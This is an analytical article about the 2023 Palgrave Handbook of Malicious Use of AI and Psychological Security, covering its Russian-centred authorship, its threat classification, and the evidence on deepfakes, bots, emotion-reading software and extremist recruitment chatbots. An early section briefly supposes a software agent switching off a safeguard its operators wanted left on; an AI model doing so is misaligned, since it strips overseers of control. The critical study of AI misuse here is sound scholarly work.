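# The Palgrave Handbook of Malicious Use of AI and Psychological Security (2023)

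## The book, its authors and its reception

*The Palgrave Handbook of Malicious Use of AI and Psychological Security* (2023) is a collection of 25 chapters on how people use artificial intelligence to influence the minds of others, and through them politics, economies and relations between states. "Psychological security" roughly means protecting people from harmful psychological influence. The editor, Evgeny Pashentsev, is a professor at the Diplomatic Academy of the Russian Foreign Ministry. Palgrave Macmillan, an academic imprint of Springer, published the 704-page hardback on 10 June 2023 and recommends it to students, researchers and professionals. The handbook deals more with public opinion than with how the software works, and its library subject headings include political communication and international security as well as artificial intelligence.

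### What counts as malicious use

The handbook is about harm that people do on purpose. *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security of BRICS Countries* (Pashentsev, 2024), a later report that adopts the handbook's classification of threats, defines the malicious use of AI (MUAI) as "an intentional antisocial action", whether explicit or implicit. (BRICS is a bloc that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.) In one of the report's examples, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, working with European institutions, took a neural network designed to find new drugs and used it to search for the substances most toxic to humans. It generated 40,000 in under six hours. The software worked as instructed, so the danger came from the task its users set.

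The handbook's focus on malicious use leaves out accidents, such as a diagnostic system misreading a scan. It also leaves out AI that acts against its users' wishes, such as a software agent that switches off a safeguard its operators wanted left on. Much of AI safety research deals with this second problem, but the handbook contains little about it. The distinction is fairly common. *Emerging threats in AI*, by Seghid, Iqbal and colleagues, also separates the malicious exploitation of AI systems from the unintended harm they cause.

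From early on, Pashentsev's circle firmly held that the danger of AI comes from people and society. In June 2019 a seminar at the Diplomatic Academy adopted a final document, which appears in *International psychological security*, published by the Latin American news agency ALAI. According to the document, AI can turn against humanity "not by itself but as a consequence of our bad will" and of the bad sides of the social order. If so, the remedies are mainly political, and the seminar put its hopes in "democratization" and human progress. Pashentsev later left more room for the worry that people could lose control of AI. Discussing the 2024 report in the Russian International Affairs Council's *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security*, he judged that narrow AI, which is built for particular tasks, was still generally under human control, but warned that society would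 need a new level of organisation and responsibility to keep it so.

One chapter describes misuse that borders on loss of control. In *Unpredictable Threats from the Malicious Use of Artificial Strong Intelligence*, Raikov (2023) argues that opponents can partly foresee decisions made with today's AI, whereas a future "strong" AI might make decisions that nobody could foresee, as he believes human free will does. He treats this as an advantage for an attacker, but an attacker who cannot predict a weapon's decisions does not fully control it.

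The word "antisocial" is harder to apply than "intentional". Intent is a question of fact, though often a hard one to settle, whereas whether an act is antisocial depends on whose interests count, and the definition includes no test for deciding that. The 2024 report names individual criminals, "powerful egoistic interest groups" and corrupt state institutions as those responsible. Two governments could both accept that description and still disagree about whether a given online campaign was malicious.

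### Pashentsev and Research MUAI

Pashentsev trained as a historian and worked on political communication before AI. He directs the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting, a Moscow association of researchers founded in 2002. Its catalogue includes books on psychological warfare in Venezuela, communication and terrorism, and strategic communication between Russia and the European Union. He also teaches on a master's programme in AI and international security at St Petersburg State University and, according to his Modern Diplomacy profile, holds a chair at Lomonosov Moscow State University, in the philosophy department that deals with language and communication. Outside Russia, he sits on the advisory board of the journal *Comunicar* and the editorial board of the *Journal of Political Marketing*. According to his 2024 biography, he has written or edited 40 books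 and published more than 250 articles.

Pashentsev says he was the first to treat malicious AI and international psychological security systematically as one problem. In *Experts on the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he dates this to a talk he gave at a Foreign Ministry round table in November 2018. An article by Bazarkina and Pashentsev (2019) in *Russia in Global Affairs* then outlined the field. Darya Bazarkina, a political scientist who works on terrorism and communication, is his most frequent co-author. The two proposed classifying malicious uses by feasibility, reach and damage, among other criteria, and used scenarios and cases to study what terrorist organisations might attempt.

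The June 2019 seminar called for a working group, and Pashentsev and colleagues founded one that year. The international group, usually called Research MUAI, studies how the malicious use of AI threatens psychological security between states. By the end of 2021, according to Pashentsev, its members had published more than 40 articles in indexed journals. He describes the handbook as the outcome of that work, and the titles of earlier publications support this. The ninth chapter, on the "destabilization of unstable dynamic social equilibriums", shares most of its title with a paper he gave at a cyber-warfare conference in South Africa in 2019. His chapter on agenda setting (influencing which issues people think important) has a counterpart in a 2021 conference paper, his chapter on deepfakes in a 2020 abstract, and the BRICS chapter in a 2020 article with Bazarkina. All of these came out before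 the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the book's main ideas predate the mass use of chatbots, even if some material was added in revision.

Part of the work received state funding. The Russian Foundation for Basic Research and the Vietnam Academy of Social Sciences jointly funded a project on malicious AI in Northeast Asia from 2021 to 2023, and Pashentsev led its Russian side. In the 2021 report he thanked five project colleagues. Four of them (Bazarkina, Yury Kolotaev, Ekaterina Mikhalevich and Darya Matyashova) wrote the handbook's chapters on China and Japan with him, so those two chapters seem to have come out of the project.

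The project also paid for the survey in the 2021 report. Pashentsev put thirteen questions to nineteen experts from ten countries, asking how serious the threats were then and would be by 2030. Fifteen agreed to publish their answers, and five of those (Alexander Raikov, Vitali Romanovski, Sergey Sebekin, Pierre-Emmanuel Thomann and Marius Vacarelu) later wrote for the handbook. The survey is useful as a record of what people in and around the group believed, but it is not outside confirmation of what the handbook argues.

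### The four parts and who wrote them

An introduction by Pashentsev precedes four parts of unequal size. The table's right-hand column shows how many chapters in each part have at least one author known to be based in Russia.

| Part | Chapters | What it contains | Chapters with a Russia-based author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1 | The growth of the threats and the slow response to them | 1 of 1 |
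| I. Forms and methods | 2–6 | A classification of threats, then techniques: deepfakes (video, images or sound faked with AI), automated radicalisation, software that reads emotion, agenda setting | 4 of 5 |
| II. Areas of use | 7–11 | The COVID-19 pandemic, election campaigns, the destabilisation of societies, terrorism, corporate reputation | 2 of 5 |
| III. Regions and countries | 12–21 | BRICS, China, US–China trust, India, Japan, the EU, Germany, US and Russian deception campaigns, Latin America, the Middle East | 5 of 10 |
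| IV. The future | 22–25 | The metaverse (shared virtual worlds), strong AI, models of social development, and the conclusion | 4 of 4 |

Measured by chapters, the book is "largely Russian". Authors based in Russia wrote or co-wrote at least 16 of the 25 chapters. Pashentsev, the editor, wrote seven alone and co-wrote four more. His solo chapters include the introduction, the classification of threats and the conclusion, so he frames the rest of the book. Bazarkina wrote or co-wrote five chapters.

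Of the book's 23 authors, six certainly worked or studied in Russia in the years around publication: Pashentsev; Bazarkina, at the Institute of Europe in Moscow; Raikov, at the Institute of Control Sciences; Sebekin, at Irkutsk State University; and Kolotaev and Mikhalevich, both doctoral students in St Petersburg. Matyashova, a master's student on the Northeast Asia project, very probably did too. At least five others worked outside Russia. Vacarelu teaches law in Bucharest, Thomann teaches in Lyon and runs an association in Brussels, and Romanovski was an analyst at the Belarusian Institute of Strategic Research. George Mason University, in the United States, lists Sergei Samoilenko in its communication department. The fifth is one of the three people who wrote the chapter on radicalisation, *Automating Extremism* (Mantello, Ho and Podoletz, 2023), which Lancaster University lists among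 its own research.

That leaves eleven authors whose posts are less certain. The Diplomatic Academy of the MFA of Russia (2023) described the book as the work of 23 researchers from 11 countries and mentioned specialists from China and India. These are presumably Cuihong Cai and Ruoyang Zhang, who wrote on trust between the United States and China, and Arvind Gupta and Aakash Guglani, who wrote on India. They bring the number of countries to eight. The seven remaining authors must account for the other three countries, so at most four of them can be in Russia. That means at most 11 of the 23 authors worked in Russia, and the true figure is probably lower.

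The book is less varied than its authors' nationalities suggest. Vacarelu, Thomann and Romanovski all belong to the editor's own group, Research MUAI, according to their biographies. With their three chapters added to the 16, at least 19 of the 25 come either from authors in Russia or from members of the group. Chapters on a region are also not always by authors from that region. Pashentsev and Bazarkina wrote the one on Latin America, Matyashova wrote the one on Germany, and four people from the Russian side of the Northeast Asia project wrote the one on Japan.

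Some contributors have worked close to government. Pashentsev's academy belongs to the Foreign Ministry, Bazarkina also teaches at the Russian Presidential Academy of National Economy and Public Administration, and Raikov headed the information and analysis department of Russia's Presidential Administration from 1993 to 1999. These ties don't make an argument about deepfakes wrong, but they matter when a chapter assigns blame between states, because the editor's employer is an interested party. At least one chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes in Strategic Deception Campaigns* (Samoilenko and Suvorova, 2023), examines both American and Russian practice.

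### Reception

The praise on the back cover comes from Marco Ricceri, secretary general of Eurispes, a research institute in Rome. He calls the treatment "organic, comprehensive and in-depth" and commends the final part for projecting future prospects. The publisher chose this praise to sell the book, and it describes the book's coverage without assessing any particular finding.

The Diplomatic Academy, which employs the handbook's editor, Pashentsev, called it the first comprehensive study of threats to information and psychological security from the malicious use of AI. Pashentsev has gone further and called it "the first book in this new area", but by December 2021 his own center's catalogue already listed a volume on malicious AI and international psychological security in Latin America and another on Northeast Asia "and the Rest of the World". Work on malicious AI in general is older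 still, and Pashentsev credits the first attempts to classify it to other researchers, beginning with Brundage and colleagues in 2018. The fairest version of the claim, which may well be true, is that no earlier book covered the psychological side of malicious AI across so many techniques and regions.

Two searches, one in English and one in Russian, found no independent reviews of the book. This is weak evidence that none exist, since the searches did not cover Spanish, French or Italian journals. They also did not cover citation counts or course reading lists, so the book's wider influence remains unclear.

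The mentions that turn up are mostly catalogue entries. MediaWell, a research service of the Social Science Research Council in the United States, lists the chapter by Samoilenko and Suvorova with an abstract but no assessment. Lancaster's record marks the chapter on radicalisation as peer-reviewed, but this doesn't show whether the other 24 were. A Bucharest university has a record of Vacarelu (2023), *Malicious use of artificial intelligence in political campaigns*, a chapter that calls for new national and international law on the subject. Universities routinely log their staff's publications, so these records are only modest evidence of interest. Library catalogue listings are also modest evidence of demand, because Springer sells the handbook as part of a large e-book collection. The hardback costs about €211 at one Romanian bookseller, more than most individual readers will pay.

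The clearest evidence of the handbook's use comes from the group's own work. The 2024 BRICS report, published in English, Chinese and Russian, builds on the handbook's classification of threats and refers readers to the chapter that sets it out. Two of the report's co-authors, Vladilena Chebykina and Yulia Shemetova, were then first-year students on the St Petersburg master's programme where Pashentsev teaches. The classification had therefore reached these students within a year of the handbook's publication, whether or not the handbook is on the programme's reading list.

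## What the book means by psychological security

The handbook's classification of threats is based on an idea of psychological security that two of its main authors, Bazarkina and Pashentsev, developed in *Artificial Intelligence and New Threats to International Psychological Security* (2019). That paper starts from a psychologist's account of what people need, adds two Russian definitions that cover groups and nations, and then extends the idea to relations between states. Pashentsev and Blekanov repeated the start of this argument almost word for word in a 2023 article, and Pashentsev repeated nearly all of it in the 2024 BRICS report. The handbook very probably uses the same definitions, although these freely available texts can't prove it.

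### From a personal need to relations between states

The psychologist Abraham Maslow argued in *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943) that once individuals have enough to eat, they begin to want safety, by which he meant protection, order and a predictable world. He thought most healthy adults in a peaceful society had largely satisfied this need, so it drove their behaviour only in emergencies such as wars, epidemics and crime waves. Bazarkina and Pashentsev, who cite a 1945 paper of Maslow's, add that people also want "public security", or confidence that their surroundings are free from threats.

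The book then gives two Russian definitions. In 1998 the psychologist Georgy Grachev defined psychological security as the protection of the "individual, group and public psyche" from information that causes "dysfunctional social processes". In 2013 Barishpolets defined it at the national level as the protection of citizens, groups and a country's whole population from "negative psychological influences".

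Neither definition depends on how anyone feels. Someone who trusts a skilful propagandist may feel safe and still be unprotected in Barishpolets's sense. An honest news report that war is coming will make its reader feel unsafe, though nobody has manipulated them. Maslow was writing about the need to feel safe, whereas the Russian definitions are mainly about exposure to manipulation. Bazarkina and Pashentsev don't mention this difference, and one study they cite on psychological security is about undergraduates' satisfaction with life.

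Grachev's 1998 definition also places the harm in society rather than in the person, because the sign of harm is that social processes stop working properly. A mass strike might count as harm, depending on who is judging. His later *Sociology of Information-Psychological Security* (2013) is more about the individual. It describes a secure person as one who can form an adequate picture of the world and act on it, partly by learning to filter out manipulation. Grachev also calls for a "harmonic integration" of the interests of individuals, society and the state, but that phrase doesn't explain how to choose between them when they conflict.

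For the last step, Bazarkina and Pashentsev wrote their own definition of international psychological security because they had found no earlier one. They define it as the "protection of international relations from negative information and psychological influences". These influences include deliberate efforts by states and other actors to destabilise the international situation for competitive advantage. Such efforts may be local or global, brief or lasting, open or hidden.

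Relations between states have no mind to protect, so the definition presumably protects what leaders and publics believe about other countries. The harm has become instability, but stability and accurate beliefs don't always go together. If a newspaper truthfully revealed that one government was secretly preparing to invade another, the report would destabilise relations between them but leave everyone better informed. A government could also stabilise relations by lying to keep both publics calm. The definition's only guidance on such cases is the word "negative".

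The concept is also very broad. Bazarkina and Pashentsev count economic sanctions as an indirect way to affect an enemy's public consciousness, because hardship makes people less ready to resist. They reserve the term "psychological warfare" for direct, often hidden attacks on that consciousness. On this view, much ordinary foreign policy affects psychological security without being psychological warfare.

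### The three levels of threat

The handbook sorts threats mainly by a three-level classification. Pashentsev sets it out in the 2024 report and refers readers to pages 23–46 of the handbook.

| Level | What people do | Part played by AI | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Deliberately distort the facts about AI's development and consequences, to the benefit of antisocial groups | None directly; the harm comes from a false image of AI | Horror stories that robots will soon take everyone's job; inflated expectations that end in a market collapse |
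| Second | Use AI to do harm, without public consciousness as the main target | Tool or target of the attack | Unjustified use of drones; cyberattacks on infrastructure; turning commercial AI systems to harmful ends; covert interference with decisions |
| Third | Use AI primarily to cause psychological damage | Means of influencing minds | Deepfakes aimed at mass audiences; hidden campaigns of perception management (planned efforts to shape how an audience sees events) |

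Pashentsev's essay for the Russian International Affairs Council uses almost the same wording and cites "Pashentsev 2023 a" as the source. In the essay's reference list, this is a chapter whose title begins "General Content and Possible Threat Classifications", which the handbook's table of contents lists as chapter 2, by Pashentsev. The reference has the digital identifier of chapter 24, apparently by mistake.

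The same technology can appear at all three levels. In the 2024 report's example, a malicious actor might spread fear of a robot uprising (first level), hack robots and use them to manipulate people nearby (second), or have robots give out false and disorienting information (third).

Pashentsev ranks the third level highest because, he argues, an attacker with reliable psychological control over an enemy would need the other two levels only as support. He isn't ranking the levels by how many people they could kill, and he accepts that threats at the first two could be catastrophic for humanity, as a third world war would be. His argument leaves open whether AI can provide that kind of psychological control.

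The levels don't measure how big or how urgent a threat is. For that the 2019 article has five simpler scales:

- **Readiness:** current practices; existing capabilities that nobody has yet used maliciously; future capabilities; and unidentified risks, or "the unknown in the unknown".
- **Reach:** local, regional or global.
- **Damage:** insignificant, significant, major or catastrophic.
- **Speed of spread:** slow, fast or rapid.
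- **Openness:** open or hidden.

These are useful as a checklist, but Bazarkina and Pashentsev set no thresholds, so two analysts could easily disagree about whether a campaign was "fast" or "rapid". The scale for reach also has no national level, which is odd for work so concerned with the security of nations.

### Three test cases

Pashentsev uses the example of a terrorist drone attack to distinguish the second level from the third. A drone attack on civilians is a second-level threat, even though it causes panic and shock. It reaches the third level if the terrorists also run a broad information campaign to support it.

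The example is clear but fits awkwardly with the definitions. Terrorists usually attack civilians to frighten a wider public, so their main target may be people's minds even when they issue no statement. The visible campaign, rather than the aim, therefore moves the attack up a level. This is practical, because investigators can observe a campaign more easily than a motive. Pashentsev writes that the campaign may "also" use AI, which suggests that it need not. In that case, an attack with an AI-guided drone, accompanied by printed leaflets, could be a third-level threat.

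The second case, a real one, comes from South Korea's 2022 presidential election, when Yoon Suk-yeol's own campaign used deepfake technology to make an "AI avatar" of him. According to a column by Pashentsev, the avatar looked almost identical to Yoon but used saltier language and jokes suited to social media, some of which deflected attention from his past scandals. Seven million people visited a website to ask it questions. Pashentsev writes that the avatar helped Yoon win, though visitor numbers don't show that it changed any votes. He worries that such an avatar could be a "false representation" that gives a politician qualities he lacks, and thinks it may be an early form of "rather dangerous political manipulation". In the 2024 report, he discusses the case under the third level.

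The case doesn't fit the third level well. The campaign acted deliberately, but its aim was to attract young voters, and nothing in Pashentsev's account shows that it meant to cause psychological damage. It was also open about the avatar, which its creators promoted as the world's first official deepfake candidate. Retouched posters and ghostwritten speeches also flatter politicians, so if flattery were enough for the third level, most election campaigns would belong there. The 2019 readiness scale fits the case better, because the avatar demonstrated a capability that somebody could later use maliciously, which makes Pashentsev's worry about what comes next reasonable.

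An economist's sincere warning that AI will soon destroy most jobs falls outside the first level, even if it turns out to be wrong, because that level covers "deliberately distorted interpretations". Pashentsev needs this exclusion because he has given similar warnings himself. In 2019 he and Bazarkina cited forecasts that 30% or more of jobs would disappear within two or three decades. In the 2024 report he notes that the catastrophic forecasts had not come true, but he still expects unemployment to "sharply worsen" as AI improves and gets cheaper.

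But other people can exploit an honest warning. In the Russian International Affairs Council essay, Pashentsev expects that real harm from AI could provoke "new Luddite" movements, which malicious actors might use for their own ends. The classification should apply only to those actors, even though they and the economist might be repeating the same sentence.

### How the concept compares with others

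Bazarkina and Pashentsev took some of their examples from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report by 26 researchers that grew out of a workshop at Oxford. Brundage and colleagues sort threats by the kind of security under attack: digital (cyberattacks), physical (attacks with drones and other machines) and political (surveillance, propaganda and deception).

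Most of Pashentsev's second level matches the digital and physical categories, and his third level largely matches the political one. His first level has no counterpart, because people can spread false stories about AI without using it. Brundage and colleagues looked only at cases in which someone uses AI or compromises an AI system, and deliberately left out indirect threats such as mass unemployment.

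Brundage and colleagues' scheme deals more directly than Pashentsev's with governments that turn AI on their own citizens. They list surveillance and repression under political security and consider these dangers most serious in authoritarian states. Pashentsev includes corrupt state institutions among the possible culprits, but his description of the three levels doesn't mention surveillance. His levels do show better how attacks combine. Brundage and colleagues put voice imitation under digital security, although it works by fooling a person. Pashentsev places deepfake scams on the border between the second and third levels, which reflects both the crime and the way it works.

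The idea of psychological security is easier to understand alongside Russia's official term, "information security". In English this usually means keeping data and computers safe, but the President of the Russian Federation's *Doctrine of Information Security of the Russian Federation* (2016) uses it more widely. According to Digital Watch's summary (2016), the doctrine defines national interests in this field as the essential needs of individuals, society and the state. *The Doctrine of Information Security* (2026), an analysis of Russian policy, says that the 2000 doctrine already covered mass consciousness and spiritual values, and that the 2016 version gave more weight to psychological influence from abroad. PLUSworld (2016), a trade publication, listed the growing foreign capacity for "information and psychological impact" on Russia's population among the threats in the new doctrine.

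Grachev divides information security into a technical part and a psychological part. The handbook covers roughly the psychological part, with AI as the means of attack, and adds relations between states to the things worth protecting. Its vocabulary may be new to many English-speaking readers, but it has been in official use in Russia for more than twenty years.

"Cognitive security" is closer in meaning to psychological security. Writers on disinformation generally use it to mean protecting people's reasoning and judgement from manipulation. The term is narrower than psychological security, which also covers panic, shock and despair. Russian scholars use both terms, as in the title of a 2017 volume edited by Kefeli and Yusupov in St Petersburg, *Информационно-психологическая и когнитивная безопасность* ("Information-Psychological and Cognitive Security").

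### Objections to the concept

The definition of malicious use has no test for what is "antisocial", so governments in conflict can each apply the label to the other. Bazarkina and Pashentsev's account of "prognostic weapons" has the same weakness. These are forecasting tools that an attacker uses to steer events against the target's "objective interests", and somebody has to decide what those interests are.

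Dropping the word "antisocial" would create a different problem. Brundage and colleagues define malicious use "loosely", as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and they judge harm from the victim's point of view. Taken literally, their definition includes police who use AI to break up a kidnapping gang. "Antisocial" sensibly excludes the police, and it is clear enough for fraud and terrorism. But it fails when governments accuse each other, which is where a theory of international psychological security needs it most.

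A second objection is that the first level, which covers false images of AI, lets people treat criticism of AI as a threat. Whether an image is false often depends on forecasts, which experts dispute and revise, and outsiders can't see the motives that would make a falsehood deliberate. An official or a company could therefore accuse a sincere critic of deliberately spreading falsehoods, and the critic would struggle to disprove it.

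Pashentsev's own evidence shows how unsettled the forecasts are. His Russian International Affairs Council essay cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published in 2024, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A similar survey one year earlier had put that date at 2060. The researchers also gave a 10% chance that all occupations could be fully automated by 2037. Someone who warned in 2024 that AI could take every job within about a dozen years might have been spreading a horror story or describing the outcome to which these specialists gave that 10% chance.

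The wording of the first level answers much of this objection. The distortion must be deliberate and benefit antisocial groups, and it can be hype as well as scaremongering. In the 2024 report, Pashentsev describes a worldwide "game based on inflated expectations" and asks who profits from it. A critic and an AI company could use the first level against each other equally easily.

Pashentsev applies the level more loosely than he defines it. In the 2024 report, he begins his discussion of it with a survey from August 2023 in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI. He then cites a poll of 119 chief executives, 42% of whom thought AI could destroy humanity in five to ten years. The people surveyed may not have distorted anything. Pashentsev calls negative attitudes "favorable ground" for threats, not threats in themselves, and he blames them largely on distrust of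 governments and big technology companies. Even so, an official who read those pages could easily conclude that public worry was itself a security problem.

The most serious objection is that these definitions could justify censorship. Barishpolets's definition involves protecting a population from negative influence, and for a whole country the state will mostly provide that protection. Grachev gives the state and society the task of regulating information channels, alongside education and law. The definitions don't exempt true statements or peaceful arguments, so a government could suppress these and call the result psychological security. Katri Pynnöniemi of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs notes that the 2016 doctrine presents Russia as a "besieged fortress" and calls for closer monitoring of the Russian part of the internet.

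Bazarkina and Pashentsev's own proposals carry a similar risk. To stop terrorists from luring victims to fake political events, they suggest that security services use AI to check the time, place, size and organisers of public events. Genuine events might then carry a certificate that anyone with an invitation could verify. This would help against the kidnappers in their scenario, but it would also give the authorities a register of opposition organisers and a simple way to obstruct their meetings. Bazarkina and Pashentsev also propose using AI to track unusual movements, though not so actively that it infringes people's rights, "provided nothing threatens them", a condition that the security services would presumably judge.

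The sources on which the concept draws give good grounds for seeing censorship as itself an attack on psychological security. Maslow listed the freedom to speak and to seek information among the conditions for satisfying any basic need, and he thought people react to losing these freedoms almost as they would to direct danger. In Grachev's account, a secure individual needs an adequate picture of the world, which a censor takes away. Bazarkina and Pashentsev ask governments to preserve democratic rights while they fight terrorist recruiters, and they reject improving perception management for corrupt elites, whether in an open dictatorship or behind a democratic facade.

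But the reply relies on a condition that is missing from the definitions. A definition that included protecting people's ability to inform themselves and make up their own minds would answer the objection directly, and Grachev comes close to such a definition for individuals. Bazarkina and Pashentsev's international definition is about protecting relations between states, and a government could keep those relations stable while telling its citizens very little.

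## The threats the book describes and the evidence for them

Bazarkina and Pashentsev had already described most of the handbook's techniques in their 2019 article. The Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy lists deepfakes, sentiment analysis, chatbots, predictive analytics and manipulation of the news agenda among the book's subjects, and the article covers all five. Bazarkina and Pashentsev relied on real cases, historical analogies and imagined scenarios, and the group's later work added surveys of experts. More of this evidence shows what people could do with AI than what happens to their targets.

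### Deepfakes and automated accounts

Deepfake software learns from recordings of a person's face or voice and then generates new ones. The obvious danger is that viewers will believe the fakes. Bazarkina and Pashentsev also worry that once people know how easily software can fake a video, they may stop trusting genuine recordings.

The real cases in the group's work mostly concern pornography and fraud. In a column on his 2022 survey, Pashentsev noted that criminals had used deepfakes to trick companies into sending them money, and that the FBI had warned of fraudsters using them to apply for sensitive jobs. He thought the practice was still uncommon and the risk "fairly minor—for now". The political examples are more often hypothetical. The 2019 article describes an imagined fake video of Israel's prime minister discussing plans to take over the Al-Aqsa mosque, and repeats a warning that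 deepfakes might be used to manipulate elections as early as 2020.

In *Malicious use of deepfakes and political stability*, Pashentsev (2020) argued that deepfakes are a growing threat to democracy because they are cheap, varied and improving. These reasons concern how easily people can make deepfakes, and don't show how many viewers a fake convinces or what those viewers then do. He opposed a complete ban, partly because police and others could use deepfakes to protect potential victims by giving criminals false targets.

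Someone who controls thousands of automated accounts can set the agenda without faking any content. People tend to think a subject is important if they see it often, so repeating a minor issue can make it look urgent. The person can also use "noise" bots to bury an opponent's posts under many others. Bazarkina and Pashentsev cite an estimate that bots produced more than half of all online traffic in 2016, but that figure includes harmless programs, such as those that index pages for search engines.

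Oxford researchers found organised manipulation campaigns on social media in 70 countries in 2019, up from 28 in 2017. The finding appears in Pashentsev's 2021 survey report and in Giuliana Luz Grabina's summary of *Automating Extremism* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Grabina attributes the campaigns to "autonomous artificial agents", whereas Pashentsev more cautiously calls them organised campaigns and notes that people partly run some automated accounts. The researchers counted countries where somebody had tried to manipulate the public, whether or not the attempt succeeded.

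### Reading emotions and recruiting extremists

Sentiment analysis finds emotionally loaded words in posts, articles and forums and infers how the writers feel about a subject. Affective computing also infers emotions from voices, faces and signals from the body. Someone running a hate campaign could use such software to find out which groups are already angry and which messages make them angrier.

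How well this works is doubtful. Vian Bakir and Andrew McStay, two researchers based in Britain who answered Pashentsev's 2021 survey, wrote that the methods behind commercial "emotional AI" were weak and the industry's claims of accuracy suspect. They were still worried, because companies were trying to fix the problem by collecting more personal data. They also wrote that social media already works as a kind of emotional AI, since platforms promote whatever keeps users engaged. People running a hate campaign may therefore be able to rely on a platform to show inflammatory posts to those who respond to them, without using software that reads faces.

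In *Automating Extremism*, Mantello, Ho and Podoletz focus more on emotional attachment than on argument as a route to radicalisation. According to Grabina's summary, they think "affective bonding", the growth of an emotional tie to a person or group, is critical to this process, and that bots can help to produce it. A "friending" bot could pick out users whom an algorithm rates as likely to become radicalised, introduce them to each other and pass them on to a human recruiter. This would let an extremist group reach more people with less risk to its recruiters.

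Some of their evidence comes from US military recruitment. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the military used a chatbot called Sergeant Star to answer questions on its recruitment website. Researchers suggested that quick, cheerful replies from bots made applicants more eager to enlist and less suspicious than they would be with a real person. But people who visit an army's website are already thinking about joining, and the army is a legal employer. The jihadist example is a bot-driven Islamic State video of battlefield statistics, sent weekly through private Telegram channels. It also reached people who already supported the group.

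Concern about this has grown since the handbook appeared. Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government, made AI the theme of his 2025 annual report (Allen, *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism*, 2025). He warned that extremists might build a "terrorist chatbot" to draw users into extreme beliefs, and that people could radicalise themselves just by talking to it (Allen, *You Talkin' to Me*, 2025). RSIS's *When AI Agents Recruit The Future of Extremist Radicalisation Online* suggests that translation, generated media and chatbots "may reduce" the practical difficulties of reaching recruits, and that AI agents that can plan and carry out several steps could be the next problem. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* (2026), a review in a psychology journal, proposes a sequence in which recommendation systems expose people to extreme content, filter bubbles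 reinforce it, and bots and AI companions help give them a sense of belonging.

These accounts of how AI might radicalise someone are plausible, but they don't establish how often it does, and nobody has yet shown that the effect is large. Isolation, a sense of injustice and a wish to matter probably contribute too, and so few people turn to violence that even a real effect of chatbots would be hard to detect.

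The handbook's work on terrorism has a similar gap between its scenarios and the documented cases. In the 2019 article's two scenarios, terrorists use AI to choose victims or the moment to attack, then spread false claims about who was responsible. The documented cases were more modest. Terrorists had used drones, and Islamic State had circulated technical training material, mostly about cryptography.

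### Forecasts as weapons and societies close to disorder

An attacker uses the forecasting tools that Bazarkina and Pashentsev call "prognostic weapons" to predict when and where a society will be under strain, and then acts at the point where a small effort should have the largest effect. Their example is EMBERS, which an American intelligence research agency launched in 2012. It processed about five million messages a day and produced more than 50 forecasts of civil unrest for the next 30 days, including the date, place and who would protest.

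The number of forecasts doesn't show how many came true, and EMBERS was a tool for anticipating unrest, not for causing it. Even accurate forecasts wouldn't be enough to steer an opponent, because someone can predict a riot without knowing how to start or prevent one. Steering also requires knowing what effect an intervention would have.

Pashentsev uses the idea of "unstable dynamic social equilibriums" to explain how a small intervention might destabilize a society. Some societies look stable but are close to a tipping point, and a chance event or a deliberate push can send them into disorder. The 2019 article lists conditions that would make a crisis harder to contain, including distrust of institutions, economic trouble, fear of losing jobs and hostility between states. AI makes crises develop faster, and if several shocks arrive at once, a government may have to respond before it knows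 what has happened.

Such a society is hard to identify beforehand. If analysts call a country unstable only after it has tipped into crisis, they can use the idea to explain any crisis but not to predict one. Pashentsev's essay for the Russian International Affairs Council applies the idea to the United States, based on an exercise in New York in which former officials and technology executives rehearsed an election day. In the scenario, faked phone calls told elderly voters in Arizona that their polling places had closed, and faked videos showed poll workers in Miami dumping ballots. The participants were alarmed at how quickly events got out of control, and Pashentsev took this as a sign that the country's political balance was fragile. But the organisers had chosen the events and their consequences, so the exercise is better evidence of what American officials feared than of how voters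 would behave.

The handbook describes the use of these techniques in elections and against corporate reputations, as well as in terrorism. Vacarelu argues that AI can conflict with voters' reasoning and cause "serious disorders of the psyche", a claim that would need clinical evidence. A convincing fake of an executive could damage a company's reputation or start a financial panic, but the cases Pashentsev cites are thefts.

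In a 2019 article, Bazarkina and Pashentsev repeated a prediction by two other Russian writers that "synthetic information products", built from modules as malicious software is, would drive large numbers of people into depression and then prompt them to perform specific actions. The article gives no evidence that anyone had built such a product or that one would work.

### The two expert surveys

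In 2021 Pashentsev sent his questionnaire to 58 specialists in 14 countries, and 19 answered. He mainly chose researchers in political science, international security and law who had published on malicious AI or a related subject. He had already worked with 21 of the 58. Seven of the 19 were from Russia and three from Vietnam, the two countries that funded the project. Four were technical specialists. Six of the 13 questions were about Northeast Asia, but nobody from China, Japan or Korea took part, because he planned to survey that region separately.

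The four multiple-choice questions asked how much malicious use of AI increased the threat to international psychological security at the time, and how much it would increase it by 2030, both worldwide and in Northeast Asia.

| | Strongly | Noticeably | Only slightly | Not at all | Other or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, 2021 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| World, by 2030 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
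| Northeast Asia, 2021 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Northeast Asia, by 2030 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Two of the nineteen, Bakir and McStay, sent in a joint questionnaire, which Pashentsev seems to have counted twice.

The written answers suggest that the experts weren't all rating the same thing. Most wrote about some form of manipulation, but Thomann thought the most relevant future threat was the use of AI "to impose a unipolar world", and Romanovski stressed dependence on digital systems and unequal access to them. Matthew Crosston, the only American, disagreed with the wording of the first question. He thought the real problem was people's failure to judge information in context, and he didn't want to treat malicious AI as a threat on a par with physical weapons. He also called international cooperation "almost irrelevant", while most of the others considered it very important, though difficult.

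Pashentsev ran a second survey in 2022, with 25 experts from twelve countries. He again asked about the most serious threats, how dangerous they were, how to counter them and what might change by 2030. In his column announcing the results, he calls the survey "targeted" but doesn't explain how he selected the experts or how many gave each answer. He also says there that the two surveys allow a comparison over time, but he doesn't give one.

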